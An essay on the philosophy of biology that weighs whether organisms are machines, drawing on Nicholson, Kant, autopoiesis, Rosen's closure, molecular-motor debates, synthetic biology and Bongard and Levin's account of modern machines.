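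Dawkins illustrated this with a computer program that searched for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 26 letters and a space there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible lines, so random typing would practically never produce the right one. The program instead started with a random line, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the target in 43 generations. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it had a target and evolution has none. In nature, a variant spreads only if it helps its bearers reproduce now.

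In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described biology as a kind of engineering. He argued that biologists do reverse engineering, like a company that takes apart a competitor's product to find out why each piece is there. In his view, the reasons they find are real even though nobody had them in mind. Helical flagella spread because they pushed cells along, and that was the reason for their shape long before anyone thought of it. Dawkins and Dennett therefore still treat organisms as fitted to their functions and study them as engineered products, but they attribute the design to natural selection instead of a maker.

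François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer who uses whatever is available, rather than to an engineer. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. An engineer would choose a shorter route, but the giraffe inherited this one from fish, whose hearts lie close to their gills, and the nerve lengthened as the neck did. A biologist who assumes that every feature is a good solution will sometimes attribute a purpose to a feature that is only left over from an ancestor.

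### Parts that come and go

A planned product usually has a parts list and a drawing. Nicholson (2019), in *Is the cell really a machine?*, includes these among the features of a machine. He adds that a machine operates under tight constraints, follows the same steps in every cycle, and can be stopped to examine its parts without damaging it. He argues that cells fit this description badly.

The shell of a virus does fit the comparison with a machine, because its proteins lock together and stay in place without further energy. The spindle, an array of protein fibres that separates the chromosomes when a cell divides, lasts only because its fibres keep gaining and losing material. The Golgi complex, a stack of membrane compartments that proteins pass through on their way out of the cell, also depends on constant traffic. It breaks up into small bubbles if researchers block the material coming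 in, and swells if they block the material going out. Biologists long assumed that most structures inside cells form as the viral shell does. Nicholson likens structures such as the spindle and the Golgi complex to a whirlpool, which lasts only while water flows through it.

Even the flagellar motor, perhaps the most machine-like thing in *E. coli*, changes its parts while it runs. About eleven units sit around a ring and turn it. In 2006, Mark Leake and colleagues attached a fluorescent label to a protein in these units and found that each unit stays in the motor for only about half a minute before another replaces it. The pistons of a car engine can't be replaced while it runs. Still, the flagellar motor has a torque and a top speed throughout, so the turnover is more a reason to reject the idea that its parts are fixed than a reason to stop calling it a motor.

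Other protein complexes have no fixed composition. In 1998 the biochemist Bruce Alberts urged students to see the cell as a factory full of protein machines, in which each step depends on the one before. Nicholson objects that many complexes, especially those that relay signals, are loose groupings that vary in size and last for seconds or less. As many as a quarter of mammalian proteins have no fixed shape. He distrusts diagrams of a cell's proteins as a circuit board, since the same proteins can connect differently in another cell, or in the same cell later. In 2000 the cancer researchers Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg expected biologists to have the complete "integrated circuit of the cell" within two decades, but nobody has produced one.

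This evidence counts most strongly against the idea of a plan. Nicholson denies that genes contain a blueprint for the cell's architecture or for the embryo. But the idea that structure fits function still holds. Nicholson himself reasons like a reverse engineer when he asks why cells use so much energy on structures that could be static, and answers that constant turnover lets a cell rebuild itself quickly when conditions change.

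### How a motor protein moves

Kinesin is a protein that carries cargo along microtubules, stiff fibres inside the cells of animals and plants. It has two "heads" that grip the fibre, and its fuel is a small molecule called ATP. The power-stroke model explains its movement much as one would explain an engine:

1. ATP binds to the head that is holding the fibre.
2. The head changes shape, and a flexible strip called the neck linker docks against it, which throws the rear head to the front.
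3. The head that has just moved grips the fibre, and the spent fuel leaves.
4. ATP binds to this new front head, and the cycle repeats.

In this model, the fuel pushes the protein as burning petrol pushes a piston. In the Brownian-ratchet model, the random jostling of molecules moves the protein, and the fuel only biases its direction. Suppose the protein can take two shapes. In one, it has the same energy everywhere along the fibre, so it wanders left and right equally. In the other, its energy rises and falls along the fibre like the teeth of a saw, so it slides into the nearest trough.

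In an example with invented numbers, the troughs are 8 nanometres apart, and each has a peak 2 nanometres to its right and another 6 nanometres to its left. The protein starts in a trough, switches to the flat shape and wanders 3 nanometres. If it went left, it slides back to where it started when the teeth return. If it went right, it has passed the peak and slides into the next trough. Over many cycles it moves right, although the jostling is equally likely to push it either way. ATP supplies the energy for the switching.

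Nicholson distinguished power-stroke motors, which move despite random fluctuations, from ratchets, which move because of them. He favoured the ratchet model. The energy from one ATP molecule is only about ten times that of the fluctuations, and in one experiment a single ATP moved myosin, the motor protein of muscle, anywhere from 5 to 30 nanometres. Some one-headed kinesins also travel in a fixed direction, though they cannot walk hand over hand. But he wrote that researchers had reached no consensus and that the dispute could not yet be settled.

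### Where the dispute stands now

*Using Catalysis to Drive Chemistry Away from Equilibrium* (Amano, Esposito and colleagues, 2022) showed that two seemingly contradictory positions on molecular motors can both rest on sound equations. *Irrelevance of the Power Stroke* (Astumian, 2015) argued from a simple model that the energy released in the power stroke does not determine a motor's direction, stopping force or efficiency. *Molecular Motors* (Wagoner and Dill, 2016) argued that power strokes outperform ratchets.

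Imagine a motor that flips quickly between a forward and a backward position, and reacts with fuel in either. The bias that this reaction gives the motor is

*K* × (*k*₁/*k*₂), with *K* = exp(Δ*G*/*RT*).

*K* is the ratio of forward to backward motors at equilibrium, and Δ*G*, the size of the power stroke, is the energy released in moving forward. *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the reaction rates in the forward and backward positions. If there is fuel to keep the cycle going, the product of the biases of all its reactions determines the direction, which is forward if the product is above 1.

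A bigger power stroke raises *K*, but this increases the bias only if *k*₁ does not fall enough to cancel the gain. Suppose a chemist increases *K* tenfold by making the forward position more stable. A molecule in a more stable position may also react more slowly, and if *k*₁ falls to a tenth, the bias stays the same. If the change also makes the reaction's high-energy midpoint more stable, *k*₁ stays the same and the bias rises tenfold. Amano and colleagues conclude that the all-or-nothing debate "is not merited". In their account, all fuel-driven molecular motors are ratchets, and a power stroke is one feature that can alter their direction. Its effect can be large, as in their model of kinesin, where nearly all the measured bias comes from *K*, which is about 1.25 million.

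*Power strokes in molecular motors* (2024), a preprint, came to a similar conclusion from simulations. The power stroke did not generally predict which way a motor would go, but attempts to alter it could shift the bias through side effects. In *Transducing chemical energy through catalysis by an artificial molecular motor* (2025), Wang, Borsley and colleagues tied synthetic motors into a gel. These motors have no power stroke, because the positions they move between are equally stable when nothing is pulling on them. When fuelled, the motors wound the gel's polymer chains around one another and shrank the gel to about 70 per cent of its original volume. Wang and colleagues say it is still contested whether molecular machines need a power stroke to generate force, but their gel is good evidence that some do not.

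Researchers have not settled how much the power stroke and the ratchet each contribute in a given natural motor. They can measure myosin's power stroke directly, and *The order of things* discusses whether it happens before or after the spent phosphate leaves. For kinesin, *Theory and simulations of condensin mediated loop extrusion in DNA* cites work in which the neck linker docks and carries the rear head only 5 to 6 nanometres, and diffusion completes the step. *An Overview of Contrasting Experimental Results on Dynamics of Kinesin-1 Molecular Motors* gives the ratchet the main role, partly because kinesin slows in thicker fluid even though it uses ATP at the same rate.

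Nicholson's preference has therefore held up fairly well as an account of the general principle, but less well as a reason to play down the power stroke in particular motors. He concludes that motor proteins are motors but not machines, because they lack the rigid parts and predetermined steps he associates with machines. But chemists now design ratchets, so a motor that relies on random motion, though unlike a car engine, is no less suitable for engineering.

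### Building with genes

If organisms are enough like engineered products, people should be able to build new devices from their parts. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler tried this in *A Synthetic Oscillatory Network of Transcriptional Regulators* (2000). They gave *E. coli* a circuit they called the repressilator, made of three genes. Each gene makes a protein that switches off the next gene, and the third gene's protein switches off the first. When protein A is plentiful, protein B becomes scarce. Protein C then builds up and switches off A, which allows B to recover, and the cycle continues. A fluorescent protein made the cells glow and fade as the cycle repeated.

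Their equations indicated that the proteins should break down about as fast as the RNA that encodes them, so they added tags that sped up the breakdown. The circuit worked, but only about 40 per cent of the cells oscillated detectably. The average cycle took 160 minutes, longer than the cells took to divide, and sister cells soon drifted out of step, as expected when gene expression is partly random. In 2016 Laurent Potvin-Trottier and colleagues analysed the sources of this noise and removed some of the circuit's features, including breakdown tags. Some of their versions oscillated regularly in single cells for hundreds of generations. The low proportion of oscillating cells was therefore a shortcoming of an early design, which better engineering overcame.

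In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome* (2016), Clyde Hutchison and colleagues started with a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and tried to reduce its 901 genes to the fewest that would support life in the laboratory. Their first design, based mostly on existing knowledge of the genes, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random to learn which ones the cell could do without, and found many that it needed for fast growth but not for survival. After three rounds of design and testing, they had a living cell with 473 genes, 149 of which had no known specific function.

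Other researchers have since narrowed the gap. In 2019 Marian Breuer and colleagues studied a close relative of the minimal cell and reduced the number of genes without a clear function to about 90 of 493. Even so, aircraft engineers do not build planes in which a fifth of the parts are essential for unknown reasons. Hutchison's team could write out the complete parts list, but they had worked out which genes belonged on it by disabling genes.

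The minimal cell also did not grow as well as the bacterium it came from. Roy Moger-Reischer and colleagues let a version of it evolve for 2,000 generations and reported in *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023) that it regained all the fitness it had lost. Mutation and selection had repaired the design without anyone working out what the unknown genes do.

### Does talk of design mislead?

In *Why Machine-Information Metaphors are Bad for Science and Science Education* (2011), the philosophers Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry argue that biologists should drop such metaphors. They say the "blueprint" metaphor encouraged people to expect that sequencing the human genome would reveal how to make a human being, as a set of drawings shows how to make an aeroplane. They think it also gives students the same wrong picture of development and helps the intelligent-design movement, which claims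 that some features of organisms could only have come from an intelligent designer.

The flagellum is the intelligent-design movement's favourite example. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe compared it to an outboard motor and argued that it would be useless if any of its main parts were missing, so selection could not have built it gradually. Biologists have used similar language. In 1998 David DeRosier wrote that the flagellum "resembles a machine designed by a human", a remark that intelligent-design advocates have often quoted. Pigliucci and Boudry trace criticism of the analogy to David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in which a character objects that the world looks more like an animal or a vegetable than a watch.

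Behe's argument fails whether or not the flagellum is called a machine. Some bacteria inject proteins into other cells through a needle built partly from relatives of flagellar proteins, so a subset of the parts can be useful without the rest. It is also unclear how much the machine metaphor helps advocates of intelligent design. Paley argued for design without referring to molecular machines, and Pigliucci and Boudry, who think the metaphor does help them, give examples but don't compare students taught with and without such metaphors.

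A defender of reverse engineering can add that asking what a part is for yields predictions. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He asked what the tube was for and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists invent such purposes too easily and replace each story they give up with another. That is a fair complaint about untested stories, but Darwin's explanation made a prediction that could have failed. Pigliucci and Boudry could accept all of this, because the orchid prediction doesn't require a blueprint. They have a strong case against the language of plans, but it is much weaker against reverse engineering.

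Boldt (2018), in *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology*, worries about the metaphor's effect on ethical judgement. People expect a machine to keep its design and to interact with its surroundings only in the intended ways, but bacteria mutate and exchange chemicals with their neighbours. Engineers have proposed giving microbes a "suicide gene" to kill any that escape. The gene makes a toxin when someone adds a trigger chemical, but mutations tend to disable it. Boldt does not want to abolish the metaphor. He asks for ecologists and evolutionary biologists to be involved whenever someone wants to release an engineered organism, though he acknowledges that safety assessments already draw on several disciplines.

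Boldt also argues that treating living things as machines makes it hard to justify giving them moral status. A moral agent can step back from its own interests, and this seems to include being able to falsify a prediction of its behaviour by doing something else. The example is weak, since a lamp wired to switch off whenever someone types the prediction "on" will falsify predictions too, but Boldt's broader point about stepping back from one's interests doesn't depend on it. He also worries that the metaphor makes synthetic biology look like the answer to social problems that may need political measures instead.

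Researchers can more easily check whether the public encounters these metaphors. For *Synthetic biology in the German press*, Döring (2018) collected every article containing the German term for synthetic biology published between 2000 and 2010 in the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (41 articles) and the magazine *Der Spiegel* (14). Reading line by line, he found 298 metaphorical expressions, set aside the idiosyncratic ones, and grouped the remaining 265 by the comparison they made. He then used a dictionary and a database of words that often occur together to list each metaphor's connotations, including moral ones. The four dominant comparisons likened doing synthetic biology to constructing, playing a game, programming, and writing or editing a text, with constructing the most prominent.

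Döring acknowledges that judging which metaphors are responsible is partly subjective, and a study of articles cannot show what readers took from them. But in all four of his comparisons, the scientist is the one who acts, as builder, player, programmer or author, and the organism is the material.

### Who gets the credit

Describing wild organisms as designed also moves their purpose outside them. If a maker planned *E. coli*, its swimming serves the maker's purpose. Replacing the maker with natural selection still places the purpose outside the organism. In *River Out of Eden* (1995), Dawkins imagined an engineer trying to work out what cheetahs and gazelles are for. Cheetahs look designed to kill gazelles, and gazelles look designed to starve cheetahs, so a single designer of both would have conflicting goals. Dawkins concluded that both animals maximise the survival of their DNA, in keeping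 with his earlier picture of organisms as vehicles for their genes.

But selection has no purposes of its own. The purpose of telling the time belongs more to the watchmaker than to the watch, whereas selection is only a record of which variants left more descendants. Selection can't want food, although it can explain how a bacterium came to swim towards it.

Engineered microbes have a designer with purposes. A company may give a bacterium a gene for a drug, and the bacterium will make the drug while growing and dividing. Boldt notes that beyond a certain point growth uses energy that could have gone into the product. A cell whose copy of the gene breaks can therefore grow faster than its neighbours, and its descendants may take over the tank. The company then has a faulty product, but the fault benefits the cells, whereas a clock gains nothing when it stops keeping time.

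## Purposes from within and from without: the argument that organisms are not machines

Nicholson's main argument against the machine conception rests on a distinction between two kinds of purpose. He calls a system extrinsically purposive if its ends come from a maker or user and serve that person, and intrinsically purposive if its ends arise from its own organisation and serve the system itself. In his view a clock has only extrinsic purposes, while a bacterium has intrinsic ones. For example, a bacterium that stops making a company's drug gains from the fault, because making the drug was never its own purpose. The distinction is much older than Nicholson, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant worked out what a thing would need to have a purpose from within.

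### Kant's tree

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant asked whether a retreating sea had left sand behind in northern Europe for the sake of the pine trees that grow well on it. He thought the sand's usefulness to the pines was no reason to say so. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the last part of the book, he called this kind of usefulness, in which one thing serves another as a means, external purposiveness. Chains of such uses have no obvious end, because even if grass feeds the ox and the ox feeds people, one can still ask why there should be people.

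According to Kant, a tree is different because it is "both cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its species. It grows by making its own substances from raw materials. Its parts also maintain one another. The leaves grow from the tree and in turn support it, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it.

Kant called an organism a natural purpose and set two conditions for being one. Each part must exist for the sake of the whole, and the parts must produce one another. The wheels of a watch meet the first condition, but one wheel only moves another and doesn't make it. A watch also can't replace a missing wheel or repair itself.

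Kant thought no human being could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical causes alone, so we have to study organisms as if someone had designed them. He did not conclude that trees have purposes, and he thought a different kind of mind might not need the idea of design. For him, purpose had a heuristic use, as when anatomists assume that every part of an animal is there for something, but not a theoretical one. Nicholson goes further and thinks organisms do have purposes.

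### How a cell could make itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the organisation they thought all living things share. In their definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autopoietic Machine*, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes components, which in turn keep the network going and mark it off as a distinct thing in space. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* describes the opposite, an allopoietic system, as one whose operation results in something other than the upkeep of its own organisation. A car factory is an example. Maturana and Varela nevertheless called living things machines, using the word in a broad sense.

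A very simple cell could consist of a droplet enclosed by a membrane, with an enzyme inside. Food molecules drift in through the membrane, and the enzyme turns them into new membrane molecules, which fill the gaps left as old ones break down. The membrane would fall apart without the enzyme, but it also keeps the enzyme from drifting away and soon becoming too dilute to do anything. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, simulated a minimal case of this kind on a computer. In their model, a catalyst (something that speeds up a reaction and survives it) turns passing particles into links, which join into a chain around the catalyst. New links replace those that decay. But nothing in the model makes the catalyst, which, unlike a real enzyme, never wears out.

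The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen built his account of life around this problem. Suppose enzyme A makes what a cell needs. A breaks down, so enzyme B has to make more of it. But B breaks down too, so the cell needs an enzyme C to make B, and so on without end. Rosen answered that organisms are "closed to efficient causation". Aristotle called whatever brings about a change its efficient cause, and in a cell these causes are mostly catalysts. A cell is closed in Rosen's sense if it makes all the catalysts it needs, so the chain of makers forms a loop.

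Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, showed that three reactions are enough for such a loop. S, T and U are raw materials from outside:

- S + T → ST, with STU as the catalyst;
- ST + U → STU, with SU as the catalyst;
- S + U → SU, with STU as the catalyst.

The regress stops because STU helps to make both the material (ST) and the catalyst (SU) for more STU.

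All three products decay, so the system lasts only if production keeps up. In the team's simulations, 0.135 arbitrary units of STU could start the system when decay was slow. With faster decay it took 11.46 units, and with even faster decay no amount was enough. When the team removed all the STU from a running system, the other molecules rebuilt it. But after fast decay had made the system collapse, slowing the decay to its earlier rate wasn't enough to restart it.

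The model constantly takes in S, T and U, so "closed" does not mean sealed. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) adds that an organism can let the amounts of its enzymes vary within limits that allow it to keep replacing them. The three reactions have no membrane, which Piedrafita and colleagues leave to theories such as autopoiesis. *E. coli* makes both its enzymes, including the ones it needs to make enzymes, and the membrane that holds them together.

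### Nicholson's argument

The argument in *Organisms* has four premises:

1. A machine works towards ends that its maker or user gives it.
2. An organism produces, maintains and repairs itself.
3. A system that does this has ends of its own.
4. This is the most important difference between organisms and machines, and the others follow from it.

If they are true, organisms are not machines, and describing them as machines gets the most important thing about them wrong. Nicholson sets out eleven differences in a table, of which these are the main ones:

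| | Organism | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and repairs it | The organism | Maker or user |
| What has a function | Only the parts | The parts and the whole |
| Properties of the parts | Depend on the whole | Independent of the whole |
| Material | Constantly replaced | Stays the same |
| What comes first | The whole | The parts |
| Effect of dividing it | Can leave working organisms | Breaks it |
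| If it stops working | It ceases to exist | It still exists |
| Who sets the standard for working properly | The organism | Maker or user |

An example that Nicholson borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin explains the row about functions. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, and the benefit stops there because the elephant itself isn't for anything. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, which benefits someone outside the machine, the person in the room.

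Nicholson cites experiments from the 1940s by the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser as evidence that the parts depend on the whole. Newts normally have two sets of chromosomes in each cell, but Fankhauser also studied embryos with one set or five. Cells with more chromosomes are larger, and embryos with larger cells made fewer of them. In cross-section, a duct in the early kidney normally has three to five cells around it. Embryos with one set of chromosomes had five to eight small cells there, and embryos with five sets had one to three large ones, which had to bend sharply to close the circle. The duct's size and wall thickness were the same in all of them.

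Nicholson concludes that the whole shapes its parts in an organism, whereas the size of a machine follows from the size of its parts. But a bricklaying robot that adds bricks until the wall reaches a laser beam would build walls of the same height from large or small bricks. The newts are good evidence that an embryo does not assemble a fixed number of standard parts, but feedback, which engineers know how to use, could produce the same result. The more important difference is that the cells of the duct build the duct, while the wall plays no part in building itself. The experiment therefore helps Nicholson only if the argument already relies mostly on premise 2.

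Premise 4 is also too strong. The row on repair follows from self-maintenance, since a system that repairs itself needs no outside repairer, but the row on the order of whole and parts doesn't. If a chemist assembled a living cell from separately made molecules, the parts would exist before the whole, yet the cell could maintain itself like any other. Constant replacement of material isn't unique to organisms either, since whirlpools do it too.

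### Cows, sheep and ants

A dairy cow serves the farmer, but she digests, heals and fights infections for her own benefit. Nicholson says that people who domesticate an animal have "hijacked" its activity and given it functions it would not otherwise have. Kant took a similar view of horses that people ride and oxen that pull ploughs.

Merino sheep are harder to describe in this way. Breeders have selected them for a fleece that never stops growing, and one found in Australia in 2015, after years without shearing, was carrying about 40 kilograms of wool. The extra wool does nothing to maintain the sheep. It grows because people wanted it, so it has a function in the way a machine part does. An organism can therefore serve somebody else's ends while having its own, even in the way its body grows. This weakens premise 1, because a device that serves its user could still have ends of its own.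 To rule that out, Nicholson needs the further claim that machines do not maintain themselves.

A sterile worker ant spends much of her life feeding and defending the queen's young. In a few species, workers burst their own bodies to cover an attacker in sticky, toxic fluid. It is hard to see how this maintains the ant. Nicholson observes that it is also hard to decide whether the organism is the ant or the colony. If it is the colony, the worker serves it as a white blood cell serves a body. He thinks the case supports his distinction, because we become unsure whose purposes are involved just where we become unsure what the individual is. That's a reasonable point, but it also protects premise 2 from counterexamples, since one can redraw the organism's boundary whenever an animal sacrifices itself. It seems better to say that the ant, like the sheep, serves something larger but also has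 ends of her own, since she eats and replaces her own enzymes until she bursts.

Reproduction raises a similar difficulty, because Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. Nicholson replies that parent and offspring are instances of one self-producing organisation that reproduction maintains over time. Kant made a comparable exception for the two sexes, which he thought formed "an organizing whole" without sharing a body. But if spawning serves an organisation that outlasts the salmon, its purpose is no longer simply the salmon's own. This brings Nicholson's view closer to Dawkins's than he would probably like, since Dawkins also held that an organism's activity serves something it passes on.

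### Tardigrades and frozen embryos

According to Nicholson, a torpedo stays intact when switched off, but an organism would fall apart. He later developed this point into a separate thermodynamic argument. An organism must constantly take in energy and matter to stay as it is, whereas a machine needs no energy to continue existing.

This is not true of every organism. Tardigrades are animals, mostly under a millimetre long, that live in moss and other damp places. When the moss dries, many species lose nearly all their water and show no measurable chemical activity. Some revive when rewetted, even after years in this state. Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where the reactions of life effectively stop, and some have developed into healthy children after decades in storage.

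Drying and freezing stop decay as well as activity. If every reaction in Piedrafita's model stopped at once, including decay, the amounts of ST, SU and STU would stay the same and the system could resume later. The system collapses when production stops but decay continues, as happens in a warm, wet bacterium that stops making enzymes. Nicholson should therefore revise his claim to say that an organism's activity prevents its decay under the conditions in which it normally lives. This would still distinguish organisms from machines such as cars, which rust whether or not they are driven.

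The repaired claim leaves it unclear whether a frozen embryo has any purposes. If purposes require ongoing activity, the embryo has none until it thaws. If the ability to resume activity is enough, having purposes doesn't depend on continuous activity, and Nicholson would have to drop the word "uninterrupted" from his description of what an organism needs.

### Robots that mend themselves

Nicholson holds that someone outside a machine must decide when its parts need replacing and replace them. He contrasts this with the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's observations of brain-injured soldiers in the First World War, who reorganised their lives around the activities they could still manage. But in 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that moved its joints to build a model of its own body's shape. When they removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found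 another way to move. In 2025 Philippe Wyder and colleagues described robots, made of motorised bars, that can attach loose bars to themselves and drop broken ones.

These robots do some of what Nicholson says only an outside agent can do for a machine. They don't come close to Rosen's closure, because none of them makes a motor or a bar. The factory makes those parts, just as enzyme B makes enzyme A at the start of Rosen's regress.

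People aren't fully closed in Rosen's sense either. Our bodies use several B vitamins as parts of catalysts but can't make these vitamins, so we have to get them from other organisms. If closure requires a system to make every part of its catalysts, humans don't meet the requirement. A person then differs from a self-repairing robot in degree, though the difference is enormous, since a person's cells make thousands of kinds of protein and the robot makes no parts.

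### A candle flame and three reactions

Hardly anyone thinks a candle flame has purposes, yet it sustains itself. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, evaporates and burns, giving off more heat. Its material is constantly changing, and it ceases to exist when it stops burning. It even passes the "switched off" test better than a tardigrade, which can be dried and revived.

A defender of Nicholson can answer with Kant's condition that the parts must produce one another. A bacterium meets this condition because it makes the enzymes and the membrane that keep its chemistry going, while a flame only uses up its wick and wax. This is a good reason to exclude the flame, but Piedrafita's three reactions also meet the condition, because they make all their own catalysts and can replace one that they lose. If a chemist got them running in a flask, it would be odd to say that the contents of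 the flask were trying to get more STU.

One response is to accept that the flask has purposes, though very slight ones. Another is to require a membrane as well, so that the purposes belong to a definite individual. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat purposes that arise from within as one sign among several, and do not think such purposes can separate every organism from every possible machine.

### Why should lasting be good for anything?

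A bacterium that meets all these conditions will fall apart if its enzymes stop working. That is a fact about causes, and it doesn't obviously follow that the enzymes ought to work or that falling apart would be bad for the bacterium. Maturana and Varela at first accepted the whole account of self-production but denied that living things have purposes. Varela later changed his mind about purposes. Since one can accept premise 2 and still reject premise 3, premise 3 needs its own argument.

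Nicholson argues that how an organism functions is relevant to the organism itself, because the organism depends on it to exist. A clock that runs slow is defective by our standards, but the clock itself is no worse off. When an organism stops working in the ways that keep it going, it ceases to exist, so nobody else has to set the standard for whether it is working properly. The functions of its parts follow from this standard. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps maintain the organism that maintains the heart.

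Unlike Maynard Smith's appeal to selection, this account doesn't depend on ancestry. If a copy of *E. coli* formed by chance, its enzymes would have functions as soon as they began to maintain the cell. If the copy swam towards methyl-aspartate, it would be failing at something, because the swimming would use energy without helping to keep it alive.

A critic can still ask why lasting should be the standard. Every bacterium eventually divides or falls apart, so one might as well measure it by how quickly it falls apart. The best reply is that the standard isn't arbitrary, because a bacterium, unlike a stone, exists only as long as its activity continues. If falling apart counted as success, a bacterium that succeeded would no longer exist.

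Weber and Varela (2002) go further in *Life after Kant*. They argue that organisms have real purposes, not just "as if" purposes added by the observer, and describe a living thing as an "autonomous center of concern" with a perspective of its own. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that we can recognise striving in other living things because we are alive and experience it ourselves. This argument is persuasive for a dog, whose body and behaviour have a lot in common with ours, but weak for a bacterium. People also mistakenly see striving in storms and in cartoon triangles that chase one another.

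The more modest reply is enough to distinguish a bacterium from a clock, because it gives the bacterium a standard of success that no user supplies. It doesn't show that anything matters to the bacterium as pain matters to a dog, but Nicholson's argument doesn't depend on that.

### What Nicholson concedes

Nicholson's distinction also explains why he concedes that the machine metaphor is useful in research on parts of organisms. The ring of proteins that turns a flagellum serves the cell as a clock serves its owner, so its purposiveness is extrinsic, like a machine's. He quotes Rosen's remark that "Ideas do not have to be correct in order to be good", and thinks the metaphor can help even with whole organisms, because the ways it fails can show what organisms are not.

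The explanation works well for protein rings but less well for larger parts. A liver cell helps clean a person's blood, but it also makes its own enzymes and membrane. Nicholson says that the parts of an organism are not self-maintaining, but if *E. coli* is self-maintaining, so is a liver cell. The liver cell therefore has to count as having both kinds of purposiveness, like the sheep and the ant.

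Nicholson also concedes that an artificial system could have purposes of its own, though he doesn't think anyone has built one. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute replaced a natural cell's genome with a synthetic copy of a bacterial genome, but they didn't build the rest of the cell. Nicholson says that if biologists built a system from scratch that then produced, maintained and repaired itself, it would act on its own behalf and by its own standards, regardless of its origin. Even if its makers had built it to produce a drug, it would be like the dairy cow, with ends of its own as well as theirs.

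His premises don't mention carbon or protein, so other materials could in principle work, though not every material would. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis "necessarily entails self-production and intrinsic instability". A body whose parts never wore out would have nothing to maintain, and on Nicholson's account its activity would make no difference to whether it existed. The same is true of a laptop that simulates Piedrafita's reactions. The laptop depends on electricity and parts that it did not make, and it still exists if the simulated catalysts run out.

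Most people would still call a self-maintaining system built in a factory a machine. Nicholson would not, so his conclusion depends partly on how he defines the word.

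## Machine and mind as ways of dealing with a system

Joshua Bongard, who builds robots, and Michael Levin, who studies how bodies grow and regenerate, think the dispute over whether organisms are machines stems from a faulty definition of "machine". In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), they argue that people who deny that organisms are machines are thinking of clocks and engines, while engineers now make things that have little in common with either. Levin has since gone further. In his view, when we call a system a "machine" or an "agent", we recommend a set of tools for dealing with it rather than state what it is, and we find out whether the recommendation is good by trying the tools.

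### Machines that break the old rules

Levin, in *Machine Life*, recalls the old picture, in which machines came from factories, did the same thing over and over, and had designers who knew exactly how they worked. Bongard and Levin go through such traits one at a time and find newer artefacts that lack them:

| What people assumed about machines | Newer artefacts that don't fit |
|---|---|
| A person designs them | An evolutionary algorithm can produce a jet engine or a robot by scoring random designs and replacing the worst with altered copies of the best |
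| They do what their makers expect | Robots that learn or evolve often achieve the requested result in a way nobody foresaw |
| Studying the parts explains the whole | One connection in an artificial neural network reveals very little about what the network does |
| They are efficient | Evolved machines, like organisms, accumulate duplicated and overlapping parts |
| They are separate from living things | Implants that manage epilepsy or release insulin work as part of a body |
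| Software is separate from hardware | In DNA computing, the same strands hold the data and act as the circuit |

Some of their examples are weaker than others. They mention machines that print and assemble almost all of their own parts, which overstates what the 3D printer RepRap can do. It prints its plastic parts, but a person has to supply the motors and electronics and put everything together. Nicholson claims that one can stop a machine, take it apart and start it again, and they reply that modern machines are hard to take apart and understand. That may be true of a neural network, but anyone can save one to a disk and run it again later, so it can still be stopped and restarted like an ordinary machine.

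Bongard and Levin accept that organisms still differ from current machines in that every level of an organism pursues something of its own. Tadpoles in a swarm swim in a circle that keeps nutrients flowing past their gills, while each tadpole competes with the others and each of its cells regulates its own chemistry. The parts of a robot rarely have aims that could conflict with the robot's, so robots don't get anything like cancer. Bongard and Levin see no reason why engineers could not build machines whose parts have their own aims, and they expect this to happen soon.

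The list shows that "machine" is a much broader category than Nicholson's critics and supporters often assume. But it leaves out the trait that matters most to Nicholson, which is whether a system's ends serve the system itself. For example, an engine designed by an evolutionary algorithm can surprise everyone who built it and still run only for an airline's benefit.

Their own definition requires a machine to serve someone. They call something a machine if it extends or automates an agent's ability to change the world, and they include domesticated animals. A dairy cow is then a machine, while a wild *E. coli* seems not to be, unless it counts as extending its own abilities. Esposito describes a similar ancient Greek idea of a machine as an aid to human work. Nicholson could accept their definition without changing his position, since he already says that the cow serves the farmer and has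 ends of her own.

### Borrowing in both directions

Barwich and Rodriguez (2024), in *Rage against the what?*, object to the opposition between organism and machine on historical grounds. They argue that comparing organisms with machines changed how people understood organisms and also what they thought machines were and could do. Critics of machine metaphors tend to assume instead that biologists took a fixed idea of a machine and forced organisms to fit it.

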